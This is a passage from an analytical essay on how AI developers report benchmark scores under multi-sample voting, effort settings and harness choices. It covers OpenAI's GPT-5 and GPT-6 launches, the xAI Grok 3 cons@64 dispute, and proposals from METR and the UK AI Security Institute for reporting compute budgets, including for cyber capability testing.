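| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 84.4 | 90.1 |
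| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 52.2 | 57.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 35.4 | 39.6 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 51.7 | 52.4 |
| GDPval (professional tasks, wins or ties) | 84.9 | 82.3 |

The gains are as uneven as those from voting on o1. Pro raised the GeneBench score by more than eight points, barely changed scores on the easier FrontierMath tiers and lowered the GDPval score, at six times the price per token. OpenAI did not give the number of parallel paths or the method of choosing an answer alongside these scores, so readers can't tell from the table whether Pro votes, re-ranks or does something else.

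The previous generations also had separate Pro scores. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 to boost professional productivity and agentic work* lists 52.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.4 scored 73.3% on the same test, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3%.

### GPT-5.6 and parallel agents

With GPT-5.6, released on July 9, 2026, pro became a mode that developers switch on separately from the effort setting. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, says that pro mode uses more tokens at the same price per token. This is slightly more transparent because the token count now reflects the extra computation. But the launch tables no longer had a column for Pro.

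They had one for "ultra" instead, a setting that coordinates four agents in parallel by default. Agents in ultra can divide the work between them, whereas in consensus every sample is a complete attempt at the same problem. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ultra raised the score of Sol, the flagship model, from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp, from 88.8% to 91.9% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, and from 71.2% to 74.3% on the security test SEC-Bench Pro.

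OpenAI was less careful in the text above the tables, where it wrote that "GPT‑5.6 Sol" had set a record of 92.2% on BrowseComp. That score came from four agents. Sol alone would also have led the table, so OpenAI didn't need the higher number to make its claim. OpenAI made the same mistake in the o1 product announcement, which quoted the 83% score without mentioning voting, but here the difference is less than two points and the correct figures are on the same page.

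OpenAI now paired its lead scores with cost or time. For example, it reported that Sol at "max", the highest effort setting for one agent, came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a broad index of tests, in 61% less time and at about half the estimated cost. According to the footnotes, OpenAI simulated both time and cost offline. It assumed fast API speeds but regular prices, so a customer paying the regular price might well wait longer than the charts suggest. For runs with several agents, OpenAI counted the lead agent's time but the tokens and cost of all the agents.

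### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went back to leading with scores alone for GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship. It reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the security test ExploitBench. A note under the tables in *GPT-6 Astra* reads, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort."

This is a new kind of selection, in which each row shows the best of several settings and two rows may come from different ones. Some of the advantage is real, because a customer can also choose the best setting for a task, but some is noise. If two settings were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of one point, the higher score would overstate the true value by about 0.6 points on average. OpenAI had a reason to select this way, at least in its safety work. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company assesses capabilities at maximum effort to find their upper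 bound.

When OpenAI did count several attempts, it labelled them clearly. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, and the table shows the single-attempt score. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving every task on each attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four. Its actual score was far lower, so its failures must have been concentrated on tasks it could rarely or never solve.

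The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the harness used to run the model. The benchmark puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, and OpenAI ran it with its own harness, which changed two settings. OpenAI says in a footnote that the changes match real-world use better and don't specifically target the benchmark, but the footnote doesn't give the score without them. ARC Prize recorded 62.7% with its standard harness at maximum effort and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's system, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The 37-point difference is about three times what o3 gained on ARC-AGI-1 by going from 6 samples to 1,024.

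### GPT-6.2 and the price of one attempt

OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol, released on November 17, 2026, mainly on efficiency. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* begins by promising better results on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens", and OpenAI reported scores alongside relative costs. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reported. It also put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, and noted that Fable's results excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in.

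Outside tests broadly support the efficiency claim. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on its index at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI's models also accounted for most of the results that no cheaper model matched. At max effort, however, GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' coding index.

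The cost of one attempt depends heavily on the effort setting. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol*, had the models draw a pelican on a bicycle at different effort levels. A drawing by GPT-6.2 Astra cost 11.55 cents at high effort, 17.70 cents at xhigh and 88.71 cents at max. The drawing at max effort cost nearly eight times as much as the one at high effort, so changing the setting raised the cost about as much as voting over eight samples instead of taking one.

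The older GPT-6 Astra cost 18.37, 33.85 and 63.21 cents for the same drawings. Since the new model's tokens are 20% cheaper, it must have used roughly a fifth fewer of them at high effort and a third fewer at xhigh, but about 75% more at max. One prompt is very little evidence, but it suggests the claim of "fewer output tokens" may not hold at max, the setting developers often use for their best scores.

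## Is a multi-sample headline score fair?

In February 2025, OpenAI staff accused xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of cheating by using a method that OpenAI had used for o1. xAI had just launched Grok 3, which has a "Think" mode that reasons before answering. The announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), reported a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025, an exam only a week old, and attributed it to the model's "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)".

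Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures behind the argument (all in %):

| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.6 | not given |

xAI compared its own votes with o3-mini's single attempt. On one attempt each, o3-mini beat Grok 3 by 9.3 points and Grok 3 mini by 4.6.

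These figures don't show which model would have won if both had used voting. o3-mini scored 6.7 points below Grok 3's score with voting, so voting would have had to remove half of o3-mini's errors to produce a tie. It removed about a third of o1's errors on AIME 2024 and about 70% of Grok 3's on AIME 2025. To report the missing o3-mini score, xAI would have needed 1,920 answers from the model, 64 for each of the 30 problems.

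LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reproduces the posts that followed on X. Boris Power of OpenAI complained that the Grok team had incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals" and wrote that o3-mini was "better in every eval". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used".

If Power meant the whole Grok 3 family, the word "every" was too strong. The newsletter The Batch reported in *Grok 3 Scales Up* that Grok 3 mini, in its usual mode, beat o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2024, GPQA and the programming test LiveCodeBench.

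### Had OpenAI done the same?

The usual reply to Babuschkin is that OpenAI used majority voting for its older model's score. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI wanted to show that o3-mini could beat o1 with a single answer, even when o1 had 64 samples. That comparison puts the new model at a disadvantage, whereas xAI's comparison favored its new model. This is a good reply for the o3-mini chart, assuming that only the older models' bars were shaded, as seems to have been the case.

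It works much less well for the o3 launch in December 2024. On AIME and GPQA, OpenAI used voting scores for o1 and probably for o3 too, so the comparison was roughly equal, although OpenAI didn't label them as voting scores. On FrontierMath, OpenAI compared o3's high-compute score with other models' scores and didn't indicate that those models had the same compute budget. xAI did much the same two months later, but named its method.

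So Babuschkin had a point about OpenAI's habits, but he chose a poor example, and a precedent doesn't make the comparison valid. An X user posting as "wh" noted that if the light part of xAI's bars came from many samples, Grok 3 was really at about o1's level, some nine months behind OpenAI. xAI appeared to be ahead or well behind depending on which part of a bar the reader looked at.

xAI's labelling was also patchy. The text of its announcement ties "cons@64" to the 93.3%, but gives no scoring rule for the next figures, 84.6% on GPQA and 79.4% on LiveCodeBench, or for Grok 3 mini's 95.8% on AIME 2024.

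### The case for reporting the high score

OpenAI disclosed the vote in its September 2024 caption but did not argue for it there. The defence below is a reconstruction and should not be attributed to any OpenAI employee.

A majority vote measures something the model can do. The model produces all 64 answers, and a few lines of code can count them. Nobody needs to know the right answer, so a customer with a new problem can use the same procedure. Pass@64, by contrast, assumes that someone can spot the right answer.

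McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much such help can raise scores. They let models submit answers repeatedly and, in half of the runs, told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the extra submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even without feedback, the scoring was more lenient than a vote, because a model got credit if any of its submissions was right.

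Customers can also buy parallel sampling. Anyone who pays for access to a model through its API can ask it the same question 64 times, and some products do the sampling for them. Interconnects cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that o1 pro picks the most common of several parallel answers. xAI later sold its own version, Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports that Grok 4 scored 25.4% on that exam alone and 38.6% with tools, while Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4%. When the extra compute is sold under its own name and price, buyers at least know which product the higher score applies to.

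A high-compute score may also indicate what cheaper models will soon do. Less than five months after o1's launch, o3-mini matched o1's 64-sample voting score on AIME, almost certainly with single attempts. But cheaper models don't always catch up so quickly, as the released o3's lower score on ARC-AGI-1 showed.

### Noam Brown's argument

Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, has come closest to defending multi-sample headline scores from inside the company. He has argued for taking large inference budgets seriously, which is a broader claim than a defence of consensus@64. He objects to relying on a single number, as in the title of The Transcript Desk's edited transcript of a conversation with him, *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*. Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, a summary of a podcast interview, reports the same objection to the usual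 grid with one score per model and test.

If performance depends on the compute budget, a lab has good reason to publish what its model does with a large one, since a low-budget score would leave out some of what the model can do. But for the same reason, a score without its budget is close to meaningless. Brown's argument therefore supports running the tests behind the December 2024 bars, but it counts equally against leaving those bars unlabelled.

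Brown also thinks that a system that routes work between models should be compared with a single model at the same budget. Comparing Grok 3 with 64 samples to o3-mini with one sample fails this test, and comparing o3 to other models on FrontierMath very probably does too.

He acknowledges that properly measuring what a model can do with $1 million of inference might take "billions of dollars for each model release", as quoted in the newsletter Signal to Noise. Running 30 queries on each of 300 problems, at $1 million a query, would cost $9 billion.

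### The objections, and how far they go

Most users get one attempt. In December 2024, Nathan Lambert expected that o3's largest setting would stay out of reach of ordinary subscribers for a long time, and that most people would get something between a single pass and a vote over ten samples. Users could buy more attempts, but a launch chart is also an advertisement, and most readers will take it to describe what they get when they type in a question. For o1, the multi-sample score on AIME was nearly nine points higher than the single-attempt score, and the model in the chart wasn't yet on sale.

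ARC Prize required cost to be reported alongside accuracy. Its public leaderboard allowed $10,000 for 500 tasks, or $20 a task. At the price ARC Prize now uses, increasing o3's samples from 6 to 1,024 cost about $453,000 more over 100 tasks and solved about 12 more of them, or roughly $38,000 for each extra task solved. Readers can't infer this from the 87.5% score alone. The larger run used 172 times as much compute, a ratio that will still hold when falling prices make the dollar figures outdated.

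Without a limit on spending, the developer with the most money can often buy the top score. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, quotes a warning about this from Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. Their example is AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from near zero on its first try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Retrying in this way requires a means of checking answers. Majority voting is harder to exploit with extra spending because its accuracy levels off, usually within a few hundred samples.

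In the Forethought article on logarithmic charts, Toby Ord objects that they make steeply rising costs look like steady progress. The remedy is to put numbers on the axis. McFadyen and colleagues mark token counts on theirs and express growth as points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. By a similar calculation, o3 gained about 5.3 points per tenfold increase between its two semi-private runs on ARC-AGI-1, and voting gave o1 about 4.9 on AIME 2024 but only about half a point on GPQA Diamond. These are averages over the whole range, and the last few samples added less. Readers can do this calculation only if the axis is numbered, so Ord's objection still applies to OpenAI's September 2024 chart, whose logarithmic axis has no numbers.

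Voting also needs answers that can match. It suits an exam like AIME, where answers are whole numbers, but not an essay or a legal memo, where no two samples are alike. AIME therefore makes voting look good and is a poor guide to what extra samples would do for most office work. Re-ranking doesn't need matching answers, but its result depends on the scoring function. McFadyen and colleagues faced the problem of choosing among answers on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria. Models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores. A small pilot suggested that having a model choose among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some tests.

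OpenAI explained the shading in a caption, and a careful reader could work out both scores, but the disclosure was too easy to miss. Lambert, who studies these models professionally, called the shading a commonly missed detail and thanked another X user for pointing it out to him.

The most awkward objection to OpenAI's side of the Grok dispute is that a pass@1 score doesn't show how much compute was used either. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous DeepSeek enthusiast who had posted his own chart during the dispute, wrote that o3-mini-high's pass@1 score deserved more scrutiny. He was right, because one attempt at high effort can use many times as many tokens as one at low effort. In Willison's pelican test, changing only the effort setting raised the price of a drawing nearly eightfold. This doesn't justify xAI's comparison, though, because a customer can get a high-effort answer by choosing a setting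 but has to build or buy something extra to get a 64-sample vote. Both kinds of score should be reported with their cost.

### What should developers report?

Printing the single-sample and multi-sample scores side by side is the easiest improvement, but it has to be done for every model in the chart. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* gave both scores for o4-mini in April 2025. xAI had also published both for Grok 3, but that didn't prevent the dispute because its chart gave only one score for the competitor's model.

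A fixed budget for every model would make comparisons fairer, and METR describes it as the usual practice. A METR note from July 2026 reviews the alternatives, mostly without recommending any. Its author observes that a raw score is fine if spending more barely changes it. If the score is still climbing, the choice of budget partly determines the result.

Testers can instead raise the budget until the score stops improving and report that plateau. This works quite well for majority voting, which is often near its plateau at 64 samples. It doesn't work for pass@k on hard problems, where the score may keep rising as long as testers add samples.

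Another approach is to measure the cost of reaching a given score. One version METR discusses divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success, which gives the expected cost of a correct answer if the user keeps retrying. An attempt that costs $1 and works 20% of the time comes to $5 per success, the same as a $4 attempt that works 80% of the time. But the user of the cheaper model has to recognise the correct answer, so the two are equivalent only where checking is easy. There is also no cost to calculate if the model can't reach the score at any budget.

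The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, argues in *More compute, more capability* (2026) that evaluators should report performance across a range of compute budgets, especially when it may still be rising. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, add that evaluators should state their protocol and compare generations of models at matched budgets.

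Their results suggest that some tests need this much more than others. Raising the budget from the typical published level to their maximum added about 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but only 0.3 on HealthBench and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied by 11 points across models. Still, a developer could reasonably report one number for HealthBench and a curve for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

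Even a curve leaves out the software around the model, called the harness. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 37 points apart, came from different harnesses, and that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. Matching the token budgets would not have made the two scores comparable.

A full set of curves is probably too much to ask for a product launch, given Brown's estimate of the cost. A reasonable minimum is to report a single-attempt score for every model at a stated effort setting and to put any multi-sample score next to it, along with the number of samples, the rule for choosing the answer, and the cost per problem. A developer that has run the test already has most of this information.

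### Why safety testers need the expensive number

A customer comparing products wants to know what a typical answer will be like. Someone assessing whether a model could help with a serious cyberattack needs to know what it could do for a person willing to spend heavily. According to McFadyen and colleagues, results at the high end of the compute range help show what well-resourced actors could do, while results at the low end help show how accessible a capability is to everyone else.

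Token budgets make a large difference to scores. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI and the security firm Irregular had earlier found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets.

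AISI also estimates a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate for the best models on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. A regulator who saw only the results from the lower cap would underestimate both the present danger and how fast it was growing.

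The right scoring rule can change as well. In a product comparison, pass@k is too generous, because users often can't tell which answer is right. An attacker usually can, since an exploit either works or doesn't. If each independent attempt succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of 64 will succeed with a probability of about 99.9%. A majority vote over the same attempts could easily fail, and would badly understate the risk. (The calculation assumes that failed attempts cost the attacker nothing, whereas in practice they may alert the defender.)

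A low score on a small compute budget is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, while a high score on a large budget does show that the capability exists. OpenAI applies this reasoning when it assesses dangerous capabilities at maximum effort. It is hard to know how much compute is enough. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the point at which more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. It is also trying to forecast results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones, which it still lists as an open question.
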